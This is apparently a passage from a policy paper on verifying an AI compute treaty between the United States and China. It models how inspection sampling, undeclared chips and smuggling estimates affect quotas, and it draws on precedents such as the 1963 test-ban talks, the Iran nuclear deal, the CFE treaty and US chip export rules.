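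Inspectors can visit a site in breach and miss the breach. If they recognise it on four visits out of five, the 68 per cent chance of visiting such a site becomes about a 59 per cent chance of detecting a breach. Repeating the inspections raises the odds by much more than missed breaches lower them. Inspectors who draw a new sample of 20 every quarter have about a 99 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five sites within a year, provided that cameras and seals stop the host from moving chips to avoid inspection.

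Sampling also suits large regimes. If 5 per cent of sites are cheating, inspectors need to visit 45 sites out of 100 for a 95 per cent chance of reaching one that is, but only about 57 out of 1,000. Counting declared chips therefore does not become much harder as quotas rise. The saving disappears if the number of cheating sites stays the same while the regime grows. With five cheating sites among 1,000, inspectors making 57 visits have only about a 25 per cent chance of reaching one.

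None of this applies to undeclared sites. The inspectors draw their sample from the host's own list, so a site that isn't on the list can't be selected. The 68 per cent would be the same whether the host had no secret sites or fifty, and inspectors who visited all 100 declared sites would still know nothing about any others. A host that understands this and wants to cheat will therefore keep its declared sites compliant and cheat at undeclared ones.

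Inspectors could in principle choose sites from a longer list of every building that might hold chips. Figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to hold 1,000 H100-equivalents, not counting warehouses, factories and military bases. If five secret sites lay among 10,000 candidate buildings, 20 random visits would have about a 1 per cent chance of reaching one. To do better, inspectors would need leads from satellites, customs records or informants, and permission to follow those leads into places with no declared connection to AI.

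### How much compute could stay undeclared

Published estimates can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Knowing who owns a chip, for example, is very different from knowing which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of roughly a million unaccounted-for chips is worldwide, and most of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. They also report that Epoch AI had located the sites of only about 15 per cent of all frontier chips, although Epoch was looking only for large facilities.

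Smuggling estimates give a more direct idea of what can escape official records in China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Its probabilistic model relied partly on press reports and sellers' claims about their stock, which CNAS considered patchy and probably unreliable.

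Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is firm. The high end depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can observe.

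China could declare its smuggled chips under a treaty, and companies that use them openly would have trouble hiding them. But if China declared none of them, Epoch AI's range implies that they would equal 15 to 80 per cent of a quota of two million, or 3 to 16 per cent of a quota of ten million. An American negotiator could probably accept the smaller quota if they thought the true figure was near the bottom of that range, but would see it as almost worthless if they thought it was near the top.

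The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI compute China could secretly obtain under the project's proposed deal. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. With 80 per cent confidence, it estimates that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is so large because the project expects the world to have far more compute by then. The same percentages of today's 20 million chips would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The estimate leaves out the chance that someone discovers the chips later.

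Supporters of the plan are more optimistic. In a summary for a podcast, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips today, which would be trivial under quotas in the tens of millions but decisive under quotas of 100,000.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements rather than seismic experts' estimates. Each government weighed how much doubt it could accept against what inspectors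 might learn as spies. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Calculation could not have settled the dispute, because the number of visits needed depended on how badly the other side wanted to cheat, which no instrument can measure. In an invented year with 50 suspicious tremors, five of them secret tests, three random visits would have about a 28 per cent chance of reaching a test, and seven would have about 55 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would have made detection certain. In the invented example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a slightly larger gain from cheating raised the required chance of detection from 20 to 31 per cent.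 Three visits would be enough for a government that believed the first figure, but not for one that believed the second.

Both supporters and opponents of a test ban used technical uncertainty to argue their case. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley stresses that this method was real but that nobody knew how well it would work in practice, because that depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces a tester would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters pointed to how hard the method would be to carry out and what a state would suffer if caught.

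Daley expects the same argument over compute. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly, and an opponent of the treaty could always describe one more way to evade it. He also sees a loop in which fear of spying leads a host to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the other side responds by demanding more access. Small quotas would make this worse, because doubt about 50,000 chips would then call the whole agreement into question.

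Daley proposes that the two sides test inspection methods together before either commits to a number, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed and tried out much of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That group took two decades, and he thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises between scientists and companies.

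## Can a larger quota pay for deeper inspection?

A leader that wants more inspection access than the weaker party would otherwise allow could offer that party a larger share of the permitted compute. Whether this works depends on how much inspection harms each side, how much each gains from inspecting the other, and how much each values extra chips.

### A price for access

Suppose that both parties admit inspectors but the weaker party has the higher transparency cost. Call it the inspected party, and call the leader the payer. The payer offers extra share, measured in points. One point is 1 per cent of the two parties' combined compute, on top of the quota the weaker party would get under the lightest inspection. The inspected party accepts if

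value of the extra points ≥ its transparency cost − its gain from being able to check the payer

and the payer accepts if

its gain from being able to check the inspected party − its own transparency cost ≥ value of the points it gives up

The table shows two cases, using invented numbers for illustration. A point is worth 1 unit to the inspected party and 1.2 units to the payer.

| | Moderate inspection | Deep inspection |
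|---|---|---|
| Inspected party's transparency cost | 12 | 30 |
| Inspected party's gain in assurance | 4 | 5 |
| **Points it needs** | **8** | **25** |
| Payer's gain in assurance | 15 | 20 |
| Payer's transparency cost | 3 | 6 |
| **Most points it will give** | **10** | **11.7** |
| Transparency-cost gap | 9 | 24 |

With moderate inspection, the inspected party is 8 units worse off than with no deal, so it needs 8 points of quota to break even. The other party gains 12 units and loses 1.2 for each point it gives up, so it can transfer up to 10 points. Any transfer between 8 and 10 points leaves both better off than no deal. If the quotas started at 600,000 and 200,000 chips, a transfer of 9 points would move 72,000 chips and lower the ratio between the quotas from 3 to about 1.9.

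The inspected party needs 25 quota points to accept deep inspection, which would make the two sides' quotas equal, but the other party will offer at most 11.7. It would offer enough only if its gain in assurance rose from 20 to 36. Compensation other than compute would not help much either, because the two sides together lose 36 units from deep inspection and gain 25, and nothing worth the same to both can make up the difference. The inspected party would have to value the compensation at least about 1.8 times as highly as the other party does.

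A larger quota can therefore compensate a country for moderately deep inspection, but may never compensate it for very deep inspection. This assumes that the harm from inspection grows faster than the assurance as inspection deepens. The assumption is plausible for a cap on chip holdings, because inspectors who have counted the chips learn little more about the total by reading the code. Under a cap on training runs, seeing the workloads would be worth much more to the country granting the larger quota. The cases also assume that the weaker party always has more to lose from inspection. If inspectors could see what the workloads contain, the United States would probably have more to lose than China, and China would then have to compensate the United States.

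Raising the weaker party's quota also changes what the other party needs from inspection. With 272,000 chips instead of 200,000, the weaker party could finish a forbidden training run in about a quarter less time, so the other party would want closer monitoring than it had negotiated. But a hidden stock of 50,000 chips would fall from 25 to 18 per cent of the weaker party's quota, so the other party could worry less about undeclared sites.

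### What a payment leaves unchanged

After a transfer of 9 points, the inspected party still loses 12 points from moderate inspection, and the party that made the transfer still loses 3. The transfer compensates for this 9-point gap but does not narrow it.

Once the treaty begins, the inspected party receives its larger quota for agreeing to inspection, but it is harmed each time inspectors arrive. Unless the quota depends on how well each visit goes, the party does best by keeping the chips and showing as little as it can. Inspectors will find it hard to tell this obstruction from cheating, as American officials did in Iraq. The party granting the larger quota must also keep granting it for as long as it wants access.

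Narrowing an inspection reduces the inspected party's loss from it. If engineers built a device that hid unrelated secrets and cut the loss from deep inspection from 30 to 16, the inspected party would need 11 points in compensation, and the other party would give as many as 11.7. Better inspection design can therefore make compensation workable by reducing the amount needed to what the other party would give.

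The two sides would also have to agree on how much extra quota to exchange for deeper inspection, without knowing how much the other values the trade. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain that adversaries who would both gain from a deal still each want the best terms. In the moderate case, the inspected party would prefer 10 points to 8, so it has reason to exaggerate its transparency cost. If it claims a cost of 15, it will ask for 11 points, and a deal that would have helped both sides may fail. Weisiger adds that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions on other disputes. He thinks the great powers have shown little interest in arms control because none of them has recently experienced the harm its absence could cause. In the model, this means both sides put a low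 value on assurance. A serious crisis could raise that value enough to make deeper inspection worthwhile, though Weisiger doubts that Cold War near-misses made governments much more willing to negotiate.

### Letting each state choose

A treaty could let each state choose between options, such as a small quota with a declared national total or a larger quota with inspectors counting chips on site. Insurers do something similar when they offer a cheaper policy to customers who agree to pay more of any claim themselves. Customers who expect few accidents tend to choose that policy, so their choice gives the insurer information about their risk.

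Suppose the deeper option brings 8 more points of quota, each worth 1 unit to a state. The extra inspection causes a loss of 4 units for an open state and 12 for a secretive one. The open state chooses the deeper option for a net gain of 4, while the secretive state keeps the lighter one because switching would leave it 4 worse off. Nobody has to estimate either state's loss from inspection beforehand, and the treaty doesn't give the secretive state extra quota for access it would never allow. The choice reveals only whether a state's loss from the extra inspection is above or below 8.

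Choosing light inspection would be a reason to suspect a state of cheating, but an unreliable one. Suppose 20 of 100 states plan to cheat, and the 80 honest ones split evenly between light and deep inspection. If all the cheaters choose light inspection, none of the states under deep inspection are cheating, but only a third of those under light inspection are. The other two thirds are merely secretive.

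Cheaters may also choose deep inspection. If it only means a closer look at declared sites, a state that keeps its forbidden chips elsewhere loses little by accepting it, and gains the larger quota and a reputation for openness. If all 20 cheaters reason this way, a third of the states under deep inspection are cheating and none of those under light inspection are, so choosing deep inspection would be evidence of cheating. The deeper option would have to include a search for undeclared sites to be worse for a cheater than for an honest state.

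Honest states also have a reason to mislead. A state that accepts deep inspection for 8 points shows that it could have accepted fewer, and the others may offer less when the treaty comes up for renewal. An honest state that foresees this may choose lighter inspection and hold out for a better offer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a menu of this kind for export licences. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted. BIS would normally refuse applications from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Buyers everywhere else could get more chips by accepting more checks.

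BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of their computing speed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), converts the limits into H100-equivalents.

| What the buyer's side accepted | Most it could receive, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| A signed statement about the buyer and its use of the chips | About 1,700 a year per buyer |
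| An ordinary licence for each order | 49,901 per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Ordinary licences, plus security assurances from the buyer's government | Up to about 99,800 per country |
| Approval of a company as a "validated end user" | About 320,000 per company in each country by 2027 |

The step up to a validated company was by far the largest, and it came with many duties in return. Twice a year, the company had to report its chips at each facility and list its current customers. It had to let BIS review its records, including on site, and have an independent assessor certify its security every year. It had to show that it could tell whether chips had left the country, for example from how quickly they responded to nearby servers. It also had to avoid ties with Chinese military and intelligence bodies and end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips. It could not train the most powerful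 closed models in these countries without permission. Most of these duties fall at levels 2 and 3 on the five-level scale of inspection depth. The customer list went further because it disclosed commercial information that a chip count would not.

The company's allowance did not count towards the country's. A country that disliked American oversight could keep its 49,901 chips, while a single validated company could hold more than six times as many. This is close to the menu in the model, except that access also came with limits on what the buyer could do with the chips.

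Nobody found out which option buyers would have chosen, because BIS began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule that, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), describes the old one as having "never been enforced". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rescission also ended the programme for validated data centres.

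The reaction to the rule offers some evidence. CSIS argued that governments in the middle group would resent a policy whose stated aim was to keep them at least a generation behind the leading models. It expected some of them to build modest AI industries independent of Washington and Beijing, and to turn to open models, which the rule did not control. In the terms of the model, such countries would have a better alternative to the deal and would therefore demand more in return for accepting oversight.

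CSIS also pointed out that a fixed allowance loses value. The 49,901 H100-equivalents would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, and that amount becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as others move to faster chips. A weaker party that accepted permanent inspection in return for a fixed quota would benefit less over time while giving up just as much secrecy. A treaty can avoid this by defining quotas as shares of a total or by raising them on a schedule.

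Export licences are an easier test of this trade than a treaty would be. The United States earned money on every chip it licensed and gave up none of its own, whereas under a treaty each extra percentage point of quota for the weaker party reduces the leader's share. The checks applied only to the buyers, and no foreign official gained access to an American data centre. The seller could also stop deliveries to a buyer that broke the rules, but this gives it little leverage over a country that makes its own chips.

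### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the general menu with separate bargains. The best documented are those with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips a year, according to Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. About 100,000 would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Chavez expected the licences to exclude Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and US inspection rights.

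Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 is an earlier example of such terms in practice. The two companies signed an agreement, with both governments involved, on export controls and the protection of American technology. A joint committee reviews compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of going to the Emirati courts. Microsoft also runs its own cloud system inside G42's buildings, so the operator of the chips is already accountable to the US government. Inspection would therefore reveal less about the host, but the host gives up control of the machines. The companies have not published the agreement, and Chavez notes that it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates.

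The chips came more slowly than announced. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. That is 7 per cent of the number the Emirates alone might import in a year. The Emirates had also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Because they offered money as well as access, we can't tell from this deal how much access the chips secured on their own.

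The Fudan article, by two scholars in Shanghai, is also a useful guide to Chinese objections, though it is not a government statement. It examines a draft American rule that officials withdrew in March 2026. The draft would have applied light conditions to purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips. Larger projects would have needed prior approval and disclosure of their customers and purposes. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The scholars mainly object that the transparency ran in one direction. They think that sending American officials into foreign data centres to read operating logs would challenge the host country's legal sovereignty and data security, and that Washington would treat the buildings as an American "enclave" on the host's soil.

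A treaty with mutual inspection would address the complaint about one-way transparency, but not the objection to foreign officials reading logs, which probably accounts for much of China's heavier burden.

### H200 chips and the value of a share

In December 2025 the United States offered China more compute with conditions attached. President Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200, a chip well ahead of those China makes, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales.

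BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, which in effect sets a US-to-China ratio of at least 2 for that chip. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out forbidden remote users. The exporter must list remote users based in or owned from China and several other countries, and certify that the chips won't go to military uses. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, or a sample of it, before it leaves the United States.

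Much of this checking happens on American soil or on paper, so China gives up little secrecy, but Washington also learns less. The Fudan scholars cite an American critic, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and who used them after they arrived. The trade offered China a good deal of compute for shallow inspection, so under the model Beijing should have been eager to accept.

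According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from this generation to China in the quarter ending in October, then said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

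The episode suggests that the value of a share point depends on where the chips come from. A quota that China can fill only by buying from its rival would make it dependent on that rival, and Beijing seems to value such chips much less than their computing power would suggest. Permission to hold the same number of domestically made chips would probably be worth more to China, but it may not be able to make them. An American negotiator who counted on trading H200 licences for inspection would therefore overestimate how much inspection China would accept in return.

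Chinese officials have also objected to monitoring built into the chips. In May 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location. In July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden means of tracking or control. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Even if the denial is true, the dispute shows that a device made by one side can raise the other's transparency cost, because the other side can't be sure what else the device does.

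Since then the United States has moved further from rewarding disclosure towards penalising non-disclosure. Under the rule BIS issued in November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before proceeding. Disclosure is now a condition of getting chips and doesn't earn a larger allowance, an arrangement that works only if customers can't buy from another seller.

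### Iran: a quota, and a payer that left

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the clearest case of a state accepting deep inspection in return for permission to keep part of a disputed programme. Since 2006, the United Nations Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The deal dropped that demand and let Iran keep about 6,100 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. For the first ten years, Iran could use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the product.

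Inspectors received unusually broad access. They could monitor enrichment sites continuously, follow the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20 years and track uranium from the mills for 25. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, a procedure had to settle the dispute within 24 days. The access covered both what declared machines were doing and the supply chain that could feed a secret plant, and a compute treaty would also have to monitor both.

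The quota was a concession to Iran, even though it was only about a third of what Iran already had, because the other side had been demanding that enrichment stop altogether. A compute quota's value also depends on the starting point. China faces no international demand to stop using AI chips, so it would compare any quota with having no limit. Iran also received relief from economic sanctions, which was probably worth more to it than the centrifuges. As in the Gulf, money paid for some of the access, so the deal is weak evidence that a quota alone could have secured it.

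Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, stopped the additional monitoring in February 2021 and removed 27 of the inspectors' cameras in June 2022. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. United Nations sanctions returned in September, and in October Iran declared the deal over.

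Iran had delivered much of its side by the time the payment stopped. It could remove cameras, but it could not take back what inspectors had already learned. Suppose that in the model's moderate case the inspected party bears its full cost of 12 at the start, but receives its 4 units of assurance and its extra points only if the payer stays in the treaty. With the payer's highest offer of 10 points, it would receive 14 units. It breaks even if the chance that the payer stays is 12 in 14, so it would refuse if it put the risk of the payer leaving above one in seven. At a risk of 30 per cent, it would need about 13 points, which is more than the payer will give. After 2018, a government could reasonably put the risk of Washington abandoning a long bargain at 30 per cent.

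The side that made concessions in exchange for inspections also lost information. After Iran dismantled the monitoring, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it could not reconstruct what had happened to Iran's stock of centrifuges in the meantime. New concessions can't fill such a gap in the inspection record.

### Tying inspections to holdings

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, linked the number of inspections to the size of each army, so the parties did not have to bargain over what each inspection was worth. It gave the two alliances equal ceilings, such as 20,000 battle tanks each. Each state then listed its "objects of verification", mostly military units and depots that held the limited equipment. In the first 120 days it had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of the number of objects it had listed.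 The requirement was 10 per cent a year while states were destroying their surplus weapons, and 15 per cent a year after a final round of checks.

Under this arrangement a larger holding brought more visits, each with the same rights and restrictions. A similar rule for compute would have the leader host more inspections than the weaker party. If the leader declared 300 sites and the weaker party 100, yearly visits to 15 per cent of sites would mean 45 visits to the leader and 15 to the weaker party. The check on the leader would also be stricter, because if 5 per cent of each side's sites were in breach, a year of random visits would have about a 92 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them in the leader's territory and about 56 per cent in the weaker party's.

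This rule narrows the transparency-cost gap to the extent that the harm depends on the number of visits. Suppose 4 of the inspected party's 12 units of cost come from the number of visits, and the rule halves that part. Its cost falls to 10, and the payment it needs falls from 8 points to 6. The leader's extra visits would raise its cost, narrowing the gap further. But much of China's cost would probably come from admitting inspectors at all, or from one visit that revealed restricted chips, and fewer visits would not reduce that.

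Setting inspections as a percentage of declared sites also rewards a state for declaring fewer sites. For compute this might be useful, because a state that concentrated its chips in a few large data centres to avoid inspections would make them easier for satellites to see. But a state could also declare a few sites and keep other chips at undeclared ones. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed requests to inspect undeclared areas, but a state could refuse them if it offered some other reassurance. Before signing that treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks and other weapons east of the Urals, outside the area it covered. The move was legal and the Soviet Union was open about much of it, but it showed how much a state can rearrange between the start of talks and the first inspection. A government that expected its chip count to determine how many inspections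 it faced would have the same opportunity, and chips are far easier to move than tanks.

The inspections ran for more than a decade. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, in a dispute with NATO over an updated version of the treaty and over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and withdrew in 2023. It mainly objected that the ceilings no longer matched a Europe in which former Warsaw Pact members had joined NATO. Scaling inspections to holdings had settled how many visits each state had to accept, but it could not keep the quotas acceptable once the balance between the two sides had changed.

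## Would the leader accept a narrower lead in return for access?

In the earlier example of trading quota for access, the leader lost the same 1.2 units for each point of quota it gave up. A leader may lose much less by giving up some of those points. If it holds part of its compute only because it doesn't know how much its rival has, inspection can make that part unnecessary.

### Planning against the worst plausible case

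Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, described this kind of planning in a September 1967 speech in San Francisco. He said a strategic planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case, not only the most probable one.

Suppose a leader believes that its rival holds between 10 and 30 units of compute, and wants twice as much as the rival could plausibly have. It therefore insists on 60. Inspectors then narrow the estimate to between 18 and 22. Under the same rule the leader needs only 44, so it can give up 16 units, more than a quarter of its quota. Its best guess of the rival's compute is 20 both before and after the inspection, so it needed the extra 16 units only because it was uncertain.

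The rival may gain less than 16 units, because the leader needs two more units for every unit the rival adds. The leader could use what it saves in several ways.

| What the leader does | Leader's compute | Most the rival could have |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before inspection) | 60 | 30 |
| Cuts its own quota by 16 | 44 | 22 |
| Keeps its quota and lets the rival add 8 | 60 | 30 |
| Transfers 5.3 units to the rival | 54.7 | 27.3 |

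Only the top of the estimate matters in this calculation. If inspectors count about 20 declared units but cannot rule out another 10 hidden ones, the top figure is still 30 and the leader needs 60. Counting declared chips therefore does not by itself reduce the number the leader needs. The leader would be accepting a narrower lead mainly in return for the search for undeclared compute, where inspectors' methods are weakest.

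In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, after earlier forecasts of hundreds. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained in 1967 that Washington had known the Soviet force was small but could not be sure how fast it would grow. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

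Compute can grow much faster than missile forces did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A rival with 18 to 22 units could have anywhere from 18 units a year later, if it stood still, to 73, if it grew at that rate. An inspection lets the leader hold less only if the treaty also limits growth and the inspectors keep returning.

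### Reasons to keep the lead anyway

Inspectors may find that the weaker party has less compute than the leader feared, say only 12 to 14 units. If the leader kept to its rule, it would now need 28 units, and its real advantage would fall from about 4.6 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, a large gain for the weaker party. But nothing obliges the leader to keep to the rule. It may decide that it has little to fear, keep its 60 units and lose interest in the treaty. A weaker party that gains from being overestimated will expect this and refuse to admit inspectors.

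The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on a formula before inspectors arrive. For example, they could set the leader's quota at twice the top of the range the inspectors report. A rival near the bottom of the original range would then gain the most from inspection, and a rival near the top would gain nothing. The formula works only if the leader keeps its promise to apply it, and Beijing would have reason to doubt that promise because the United States left the Iran deal.

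A leader also wants compute for reasons unrelated to its rival's holdings. Suppose its companies need 55 units to serve their customers. The same chips can count towards the security margin, so the leader wants 55 units or twice the rival's top figure, whichever is larger. It wants 60 units before inspection and 55 afterwards, a reduction of 5 units instead of 16. If its companies need 70, inspection does not reduce the amount it wants.

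*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a typical 100-megawatt American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime and that each year of delay in opening it costs about $550 million. At that rate, a treaty that postponed 10 gigawatts of new data centres by a year would cost their owners about $55 billion. The loss would be smaller if scarcity raised the price of the remaining compute, but customers would then pay the difference.

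Finally, a narrower lead leaves less room for inspectors to be wrong. With 60 units against a rival's 20, the leader keeps its 2-to-1 margin even if the rival hides another 10. With 44 units, it loses that margin if the rival hides more than 2. The host can also expel inspectors at short notice, while a leader that cut its quota would need time to rebuild. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation. During those two years the leader would have fewer chips and become less certain how many its rival had.

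### How large the American lead is

The most recent measurements come from late October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share is still rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same data, puts the American share of each year's new compute at 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

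China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many were weaker models. Epoch AI could track the chips through customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by the power the chips draw, and assumes it will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031.

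These shares look more precise than the evidence allows. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed attempt to estimate a total, adds up the chips from each source of supply.

| Source of China's compute | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
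|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

China's total is about 14 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, or about 9 per cent without the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's. Negotiators would have to decide whose quota rented chips count towards, and that decision alone would move China's total by about a million.

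A companion article estimated how many chips China would need to train its models and serve their users. It also reached 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that both estimates were on the right track. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's demand calculation gives a minimum of about 558,000 chips and reaches 2.8 million only if China uses 20 per cent of its capacity at any time. At 40 per cent, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

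The United States has about 72 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million. Under the planning rule, it would need 9.6 million to keep a 2-to-1 margin over the top estimate for China, 4.8 million. If that margin were enough, it could give up almost 5 million today without any inspections. It has not offered this, so either its standard is much stricter or it values the lead for other reasons. If its standard is the present 3-to-1 margin over the top estimate, inspections that narrowed the estimate of China's total to between 2.5 and 3.1 million would cut what it needs from 14.4 million to 9.3 million.

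But inspectors in China could not remove all of this doubt. The widest range of estimates, in absolute terms, is for chips rented abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. Washington can learn about these chips by making cloud companies identify their customers, as ChinaTalk recommends, and the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies goes some way towards this. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* raises the possibility that Chinese customers will move from Malaysia to data centres near Washington, but American officials could at least count the chips there. Each such measure narrows the estimate without a concession to Beijing, and so reduces how much of its lead the United States would give up for access.

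Smuggled chips are different because the missing evidence is in China. Epoch AI's model of smuggling assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade has come to light. Inspectors who counted chips by type in Chinese data centres could narrow that range considerably, but that count would probably also hurt China most.

### The case for keeping the lead

*2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, says that the United States and its allies should aim to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. It mainly argues that whoever builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for using them. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems for repression, cyberattacks and military advantage. It also thinks a lead in compute grows over time, since a company with more chips can run more experiments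 and so find better algorithms. It wants the US government to close the routes through which Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, including by renting them.

Anthropic also argues for the lead on safety grounds. If Chinese models were level or only slightly behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

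On this view, access is a poor substitute for the lead, because an accurate count of China's chips would not give American companies more time to test their models or stop the Chinese government from using its own. Others value the lead as a source of influence. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the country that supplies most of the world's compute will have leverage over the rules for its use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. A larger Chinese quota would have a similar effect if the United States filled it with exports.

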